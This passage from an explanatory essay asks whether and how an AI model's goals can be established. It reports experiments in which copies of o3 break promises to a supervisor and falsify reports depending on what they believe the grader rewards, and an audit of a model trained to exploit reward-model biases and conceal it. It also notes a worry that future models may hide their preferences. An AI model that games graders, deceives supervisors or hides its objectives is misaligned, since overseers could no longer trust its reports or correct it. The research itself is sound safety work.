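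Højmark and colleagues averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. From the earliest version to the latest, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other parties, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the other sets, and they don't know why.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

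| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. For the style experiments, Højmark and colleagues used the logarithm of this odds ratio, because a percentage already near 0 or 100 has little room to move. In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports, the effect was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

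This is strong evidence that the late copies' honesty depended on what they thought the grader wanted. It is weaker evidence about other models because it comes from a single training run.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't replicate. Olmo may simply not have become a reward-seeker. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the recipe doesn't suit it.

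### From the taught copies back to the original

Inferring a goal from these results requires assuming that the copies believe the documents, that they act on those beliefs, and that the teaching did not change their goals.

A copy that never absorbed the documents would have a gap of about zero, whatever it wanted. Models sometimes stated the taught preferences correctly when asked but didn't use them during a task. In a comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. Højmark and colleagues share this worry about future models, which might notice that their beliefs had been changed and hide their preferences.

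Better absorption could also make the gap grow. Suppose the gap between two parties is the difference in the weights a model gives them, multiplied by how well it absorbed the documents. Suppose also that the grader has a weight of 3, and users and leaders have a weight of 1 each. If later versions absorb the documents twice as well, the grader's gap over users doubles from 2 to 4, but the gap between users and leaders stays at 0. So the small changes among the other parties don't rule out this explanation by themselves. Højmark and colleagues considered it separately, along with the possibility that later versions remember more because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither accounts for the results.

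The teaching may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, since both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than the version they came from. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient to the models. Comparing the two copies removes any change they share, but their values could still differ if a model picks up values more readily from documents about graders than from documents about executives. Such a model might come to value finishing the task for its own sake, without wanting anyone's approval.

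Even if the beliefs changed exactly as intended, the method doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. If the grader lost its power over the model, only a model that wanted approval for its own sake would still have a reason to please it.

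Another difficulty is that nobody ran this test on o3 itself. The teaching altered the weights, so the taught copies have different input-output functions from the original. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they are drawing conclusions about one model from experiments on another.

How a network responds to further training isn't a behavioral property. Take the two tiny networks from the start, with weights 2 and 3 in one and 6 and 1 in the other. Both multiply their input by 6. Now train each for one step to turn an input of 1 into 7, using ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.01. Each weight increases by 0.01 times the other weight:

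- The weights 2 and 3 become 2.03 and 3.02, so the first network now multiplies by about 6.13.
- The weights 6 and 1 become 6.01 and 1.06, so the second now multiplies by about 6.37.

The networks started with the same function and received the same training, but their outputs now differ. A lookup table copied from o3 would be a more extreme case. One could rewrite its rows for magazine articles without changing its rows for coding tasks, so a table trained this way would have no grader gap.

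Applying the result back to o3 therefore requires an assumption about mechanism. Roughly, o3 must already have a mechanism that uses beliefs about the grader to choose actions, and the teaching must have changed those beliefs without building or rebuilding the mechanism. This assumption is reasonable, particularly since the documents never demonstrate the behavior that the test measures, but no amount of observing o3's outputs would establish it.

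A behaviorist could try to do without the premise by treating the taught copies as a rough guide to o3's own policy, which includes what o3 would do after reading a prompt that convinced it that its grader had changed. Nobody knows how to write that prompt, so the researchers use training instead. This seems a fair reading of the experiment, but it still assumes that training on documents has much the same effect as a convincing prompt would, and whether it does depends on how the network works.

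A reward-seeker might be so certain that its graders reward help that no prompt could persuade it otherwise. Like Putnam's Spartans, who feel pain but never show it, it would never reveal its motive, and its policy could match a sincere helper's on every input. Teaching both models that graders don't reward help might still make them behave differently, because changing the weights can dislodge a belief that no prompt could. An internalist would say that the teaching had revealed a goal that was already there. An interpretationist could answer that the two models had the same goal until the teaching gave them different ones.

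### A search for a planted objective

Højmark and colleagues knew which goals they were looking for, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a goal without knowing it in advance. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the networks that grade answers during some kinds of training. One of the biases was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

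The model also exploited the remaining five, which it had read about but never been trained to exploit. This is good evidence that it hadn't just learned 47 separate habits, since a single aim of doing whatever reward models like would lead it to exploit the other five as well.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

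The fourth team's failure is only weak evidence that behavior wasn't enough and that internal access was. That team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the biases outright. A team with the data and no weights might have done just as well. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with prompts alone.

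Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replication of the model, along with its datasets, so that others could test auditing methods on it. They did not repeat the contest, so their work adds nothing to the comparison between teams. A better comparison would give several teams only the weights and several others only the data.

The fourth team failed because it had observed only some of the model's outputs, not its full input-output function. The hidden objective did affect the model's outputs, since it led the model to add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. The team's failure therefore gives no reason to think that two models with the same input-output function could have different goals.

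### What training history can add

Marks and colleagues could judge the teams' answers because they knew how they had trained the model. Most models have no deliberately planted goal, but their training history may still support some claims about their goals more than others.

Comparing versions of a model saved during training can show when a tendency appeared. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often the Olmo models remark that someone may be testing them. Such remarks were very rare (about 1%) during pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text. They became much more common when it learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Their frequency differs by a factor of roughly two between two releases that are identical except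 for about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. These comparisons show which training stage to examine, though they don't show what the model wants.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues want to explain such changes as well as date them. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training setups.

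*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, for a similar purpose. Let s be how strongly a response has some trait, and let w be the factor by which one training update multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

The first term measures selection, in which a trait spreads because responses that have it become more likely. The second measures changes in the trait score of the same response. Suppose 10% of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader, and an update multiplies the probability of each of those by 1.5, raising their share to 15%. If nothing else about the responses changes, the second term is zero and selection accounts for all five percentage points.

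A trait can spread in this way without increasing reward, as long as it tends to occur in responses that are rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school math problems for 20 steps and tracked three features of its internal activity. They held each feature's value fixed for any given text, so its average could change only if the model wrote different text. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether its average rose or fell. This calls for caution in making claims about a model's goals, since reasoning about graders might become more common during training because careful responses happen to include it, not because it helps the model score well.

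Training history can also suggest which goals to expect. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

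If 10,000 graded attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets about ten chances to be rewarded, while a strategy that works everywhere gets up to 10,000. But trying to help the user also works everywhere, as long as graders reward help. Varied environments therefore discourage narrow habits without obviously favoring either of the goals that Højmark and colleagues want to separate.

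If wanting to help and wanting a high grade always earned the same reward, reinforcement learning wouldn't favor one over the other. Suppose the wish to help drives 9% of responses and the wish for a high grade drives 1%. An update that makes the first kind of response five times as common does the same for the second, giving 45% and 5%, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1. Which goal ends up more common then depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning began. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this dependence.

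But graders make mistakes, and those mistakes favor the model that wants the grade. If the mistakes give that model's responses a relative advantage of 1% per update, 500 updates shift the odds by a factor of about 145, from 9 to 1 in favor of helping to about 16 to 1 in favor of seeking a grade. A record of how often the graders and the users disagreed in training is therefore evidence about a model's goals. It gives an observer grounds for giving some candidate goals more weight than others, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed the policy can't provide.

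These calculations take the trait as given. The Price equation works equally well for the use of double quotation marks, a feature of a model's internal activity, or a tendency to mention graders, so researchers must still decide which trait would count as wanting a high grade.

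## Writing a goal claim that a verifier can check

Suppose a company wants to prove to a regulator that its model pursues one goal and not another. The company needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and "this system wants X" is not yet precise enough. It could make the claim precise in several ways, and which systems count as having goals depends on the one it chooses.

An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a precisely stated claim. The verifier asks questions, checks the answers, and accepts or rejects the claim. The exchange must meet two conditions. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false one, except with some small probability s. Even s = ½ can be enough if the verifier repeats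 the exchange with fresh random questions, since a dishonest prover would pass all of 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and prove its answer. For 30 and 42, the model should answer 6 and supply the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier can check that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6.

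A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time. A model trained on accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples raised the proof rate to 96.0%. An answer can still be right when its proof fails, but a successful proof guarantees that it is.

The model proves that an output is correct, which gives no information about the model's goals. Soundness holds against every prover, so even a model that wanted to mislead its user couldn't get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues' verifier receives only the prover's replies, so it accepts two models with the same input-output function equally often. The ability to prove one's answers is therefore a behavioral property that a lookup table could have.

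Before the proof starts, someone has to supply the ground truth, a function that specifies the correct answer for every input. Mathematicians agree on what a greatest common divisor is, but they have no comparable definition of wanting something.

### Two networks and five statements

The robot from earlier switches rooms when it is in the hall and stays when it is in the kitchen. Two small networks can each compute this policy. Each receives (1, 0) in the hall and (0, 1) in the kitchen. The robot stays if the network's output is positive and switches rooms if it is negative.

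The table network stores −1 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, and returns the number for the current room.

The search network stores a reward of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. It also stores a model of the house, in which staying keeps the robot where it is and switching takes it to the other room. It works out the reward each action would bring, then returns the reward for staying minus the reward for switching. The result is 0 − 1 = −1 in the hall and 1 − 0 = 1 in the kitchen, so the two networks always give the same result.

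Let R be the reward function that gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Each statement below is one way to make "this robot wants to be in the kitchen" precise.

| Name | Statement | Table network | Search network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | The robot never leaves the kitchen. | True | True |
| Optimality | Over ten steps in a model of the house, the robot collects within 0.1 of the highest possible total of R. | True | True |
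| Prediction | R predicts the robot's choices better than every rival on a list, if the robot chooses noisily. | True | True |
| Intervention | Raising the number stored for the hall can make the robot go to the hall and stay there. | False | True |
| Adaptation | The robot would have had a different policy if its two actions had had each other's effects. | Depends on how it was made | Depends on how it was made |

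### Statements about the policy

The rule, optimality and prediction statements describe behavioral properties, so each is either true of both networks or false of both. A verifier can check the rule by running a network on its two inputs. But the rule is a poor version of the goal claim, because it is also true of a robot that never moves.

The optimality statement says that

V(π, R, M) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, R, M) − 0.1,

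where π is the robot's policy, M is the model of the house and V is the expected total reward over ten steps. Starting in the hall, the robot reaches the kitchen on its first step and collects 10, the maximum. The result depends on M. In a house where the two actions have each other's effects, the same policy keeps the robot in the hall for all ten steps, and it collects nothing.

For the prediction statement, as for a goal-directedness score, someone has to supply a list of rivals and a model of rationality. Suppose the robot chooses like the noisy planner, which favors higher immediate rewards but sometimes picks lower ones. The table shows the probability of the robot's actual choices under each reward function.

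| What earns reward | Switches in the hall | Stays in the kitchen | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for the kitchen (R) | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| 1 for the kitchen, plus 0.5 for staying put | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 for staying put | 27% | 73% | 20% |
| 1 for the hall | 27% | 27% | 7% |

R predicts best, so the statement is true, but small changes to its wording can make it false. If we add a rival that gives 2 for the kitchen, R loses to it by 53% to 78%, even though the rival is the same goal in different units. MEG avoids this by fitting the amount of noise separately for each reward function. With almost no noise, however, R and the reward function with a bonus for staying put both predict the robot's choices almost perfectly, so R no longer beats every rival. If we also allow the robot to prefer lower rewards, the reward function for the hall does equally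 well. A verifier could check any of these versions, so someone has to choose one.

### Optimal for R without wanting R

Suppose a verifier accepts a sound proof that the robot's policy is optimal for R. The proof applies to both networks, so it can't settle a dispute between someone who thinks only the search network has a goal and someone who thinks both do.

A system can also be optimal by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but that isn't why it blocks the pipe. They think Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the comparison is based only on what a system actually does. That criticism may be too harsh, since modeling the rock as a device that always does nothing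 would predict its behavior perfectly.

The same policy can also be optimal for several goals. If the robot gets an extra 0.5 for staying put, it collects 1 on its first step and 1.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 14.5, which is again the maximum. A second proof could therefore show that the policy is optimal for this reward function too. But the two goals would lead to different behavior in a house where the kitchen door almost always stuck. A robot rewarded only for being in the kitchen would keep trying the door, while one also rewarded for staying put would remain in the hall.

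Other goals are even harder to separate. If the kitchen is the only warm room, "be in the kitchen" and "be somewhere warm" give the same reward in every state of the model, so no proof about that model can distinguish them. These are the alternatives if we assume that the robot is rational. Without that assumption, every other goal is possible too, because it can be paired with a degenerate planner that produces the same behavior.

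Wanting R doesn't guarantee optimality either. A robot with a mistaken map might want to be in the kitchen and never get there. But a proof of optimality could be all the owner needs. If the model of the house is accurate, the proof guarantees that the robot will go to the kitchen, whatever it wants.

### Changing a stored number

The intervention statement requires access to the weights. In the search network, raising the hall's stored reward from 0 to 2 changes both of the robot's choices. In the hall, the network computes 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot stays. In the kitchen, it computes 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot leaves. This is how a robot that wanted to be in the hall would behave.

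In the table network, raising the hall's number from −1 to 2 makes the robot stay in the hall, but it still stays in the kitchen too. No change to a single number can make this robot seek the hall, because each number controls its choice in only one room.

This statement is as formal as the one about optimality. Anyone who has the weights can change the number, run the network on both inputs and compare its choices with the best policy for the new goal. But its truth value can change when an engineer rewrites the network without changing its outputs. The search network multiplies its two stored rewards by a fixed matrix that represents the effects of staying and switching:

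(0, 1) × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = (−1, 1).

An engineer could save time by doing this multiplication in advance and storing the answer. The resulting table network gives the same outputs on every input, but the intervention statement is now false. As with McDermott's program that becomes a table, internalists and interpretationists could disagree about whether the speed-up removes the robot's goal.

The choice of component also matters. If the whole list of stored numbers can count as one component, the table network passes a similar test, because swapping −1 and 1 makes the robot go to the hall and stay there. The statement should also identify the component by its role rather than its position, so that reordering the stored numbers can't make the statement false.

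A large network has no numbers labeled as rewards, so researchers must first find a candidate component. They must also say how a system with the new goal should behave, which requires a model of rationality. An intervention statement therefore needs some of the same assumptions as a prediction statement, even though it is about the network's internals.

### Whether the system would have adapted

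Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it goes left, the chance is 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these chances are reversed, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will go left.

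The method can also separate ends from means, which is hard to do with a goal-directedness score. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice. One that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting, because the ice still affects whether it gets there.

Now suppose the effects of the robot's two actions are swapped. Neither trained network can adapt, because its only input is the current room. But if the robot's makers trained either network by reinforcement learning in the house, the same training in the altered house would probably have produced the opposite policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy together with its training process is an agent, but that the trained policy alone generally is not. They say the same of a thermostat. If someone changed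 the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would operate as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

A person could also fill in the table network by tossing a coin for each room. This would have a 1 in 4 chance of producing the same table as training did, but changing the effects of the robot's actions would not have changed how the coins landed. So the adaptation statement can be true of one network and false of another with the same weights. Checking the statement requires information about how each network was produced.

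The case is different for a system that can be told about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that people usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions have new consequences. A language model might do the same if its prompt described the change. Its adaptation would then be part of its input-output function, so a big enough lookup table could adapt in the same way.

How one part of a system was made can matter too. A system that recommends content might learn to push users toward extreme views because people with such views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not help if developers built the user model from records of past clicks. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then change the records, the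 user model and finally the recommendations. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which it might not do with a user model obtained in some other way.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof rests on five assumptions. One is that every agent maximizes its expected utility in every altered version of the world, so the proof still assumes that agents are rational. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. A researcher who leaves out the cheese will conclude that the mouse's goal is to be in a certain place.

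MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the one for how slippery the ice is, without a clear rule for doing so. They describe essentially the same mouse with and without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the labeled version. This is a good objection to using the procedure to detect agents automatically, but it is less of a problem for a verifier, who can ask the prover to state the labels as part of the claim.

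### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof

No algorithm can check claims of this kind for every program. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program has the robot's policy. For any program A, we could write a new program that first runs A and then follows the robot's policy. The new program has the robot's policy if A eventually stops, but never chooses an action if A runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether A stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

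Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, generalizes this argument. It applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The requirement that the property depend only on the function is the invariance test. So if having a certain goal is a behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that goal.

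Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He notes that it doesn't cover facts about a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, but argues that safety concerns what a system does. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend building AI systems from operations that developers have already proved to be aligned, and ensuring that the systems always halt, instead of checking arbitrary models afterward.

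The theorem concerns a single method that must work for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions against reading the theorem as a claim about particular functions. Each of the robot's networks has only two possible inputs and stops after a few additions and multiplications, so a verifier can run it on both inputs and check any statement about the policy.

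In principle, a verifier can also exhaustively check any fixed network that has finitely many inputs and always finishes its calculation. A language model with a maximum prompt length meets these conditions, although running it on every prompt would take impossibly long. If engineers connect the model to an unlimited external memory and let it run indefinitely, the combined system no longer meets them, and exhaustive checking may never finish.

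A proof doesn't always have to examine every input separately. If engineers remove *lobster* from a model's output vocabulary, they can prove, without trying any prompts, that the model will never output that word. Software tools called model checkers test whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. *iSMC* (2026) combines a model checker with an interactive proof, so a verifier doesn't have to take the result on trust.

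Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though possibly too hard to check in practice. He also argues that a system that modifies itself could take on many configurations, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. This doesn't rule out a proof about the current weights, but the developers would need a new proof after an update.

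### Which premises a proof needs

Someone who accepts a proof of the optimality statement must already accept several premises, including that the verifier works. Amit and colleagues expect a person to prove the verifier's soundness from its specification, so this premise can itself be proved. The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption, which is unrealistic for a human verifier, and sets separate limits on the resulting errors.

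The regulator must also know that the proof is about the model the company actually runs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes "proofs of inference", which certify that a given model produces a given output for a given input, and "proofs of learning", which certify that developers trained a model with certain data and settings. In the version proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the verifier saves work by checking only some of the recorded training steps. The choice of steps matters, since checking 50 of 1,000 steps at random would give only a 5% chance of catching a single forged one.

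A proof of learning establishes what training did, but the adaptation statement is about what training would have done in a different house. If the training program and the house are both software, the developers can reverse what the two actions do, run the training again and prove what it produced. They can't do this if part of the process was a human designer's judgment.

Another premise is that the model of the house is accurate. When the house is simulated, a proof can show that the model matches the simulation's code. For a real house, there is only evidence, because a door that works in a thousand tests may still stick the next day.

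Some premises may depend on human judgment, such as whether a certain mistake is normal for a rational agent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that classical interactive proofs require a mathematically defined computation, which human judgment doesn't provide. They treat the person as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Earlier researchers had shown that no interactive proof can efficiently handle every computation that consults an oracle, because the result might depend on every answer.

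Chen and colleagues found a method that lets the verifier check only a sample of the answers, as long as changing a small fraction of the answers can't change the result. For example, if at least 5% of the answers must be wrong to change the result, a random sample of 100 will include a wrong one more than 99% of the time. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can help meet this condition. The company could then prove that a panel of people would judge that the robot wants to be in the kitchen. But the regulator would still have to accept that the panel's judgment is a good guide to what the robot wants.

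The remaining premises connect the formal statement to the goal claim. They include the model of rationality, the list of rivals and, most importantly, the assumption that any system that satisfies the statement wants R. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. A more general theory of wanting might imply one of them, but then that theory becomes the premise. An interpretationist might accept the prediction statement as a definition of wanting R, while an internalist might insist on something like the intervention statement. Both could check the same proof about the table network, find no mistakes, and still disagree about whether the robot wants to be in the kitchen.
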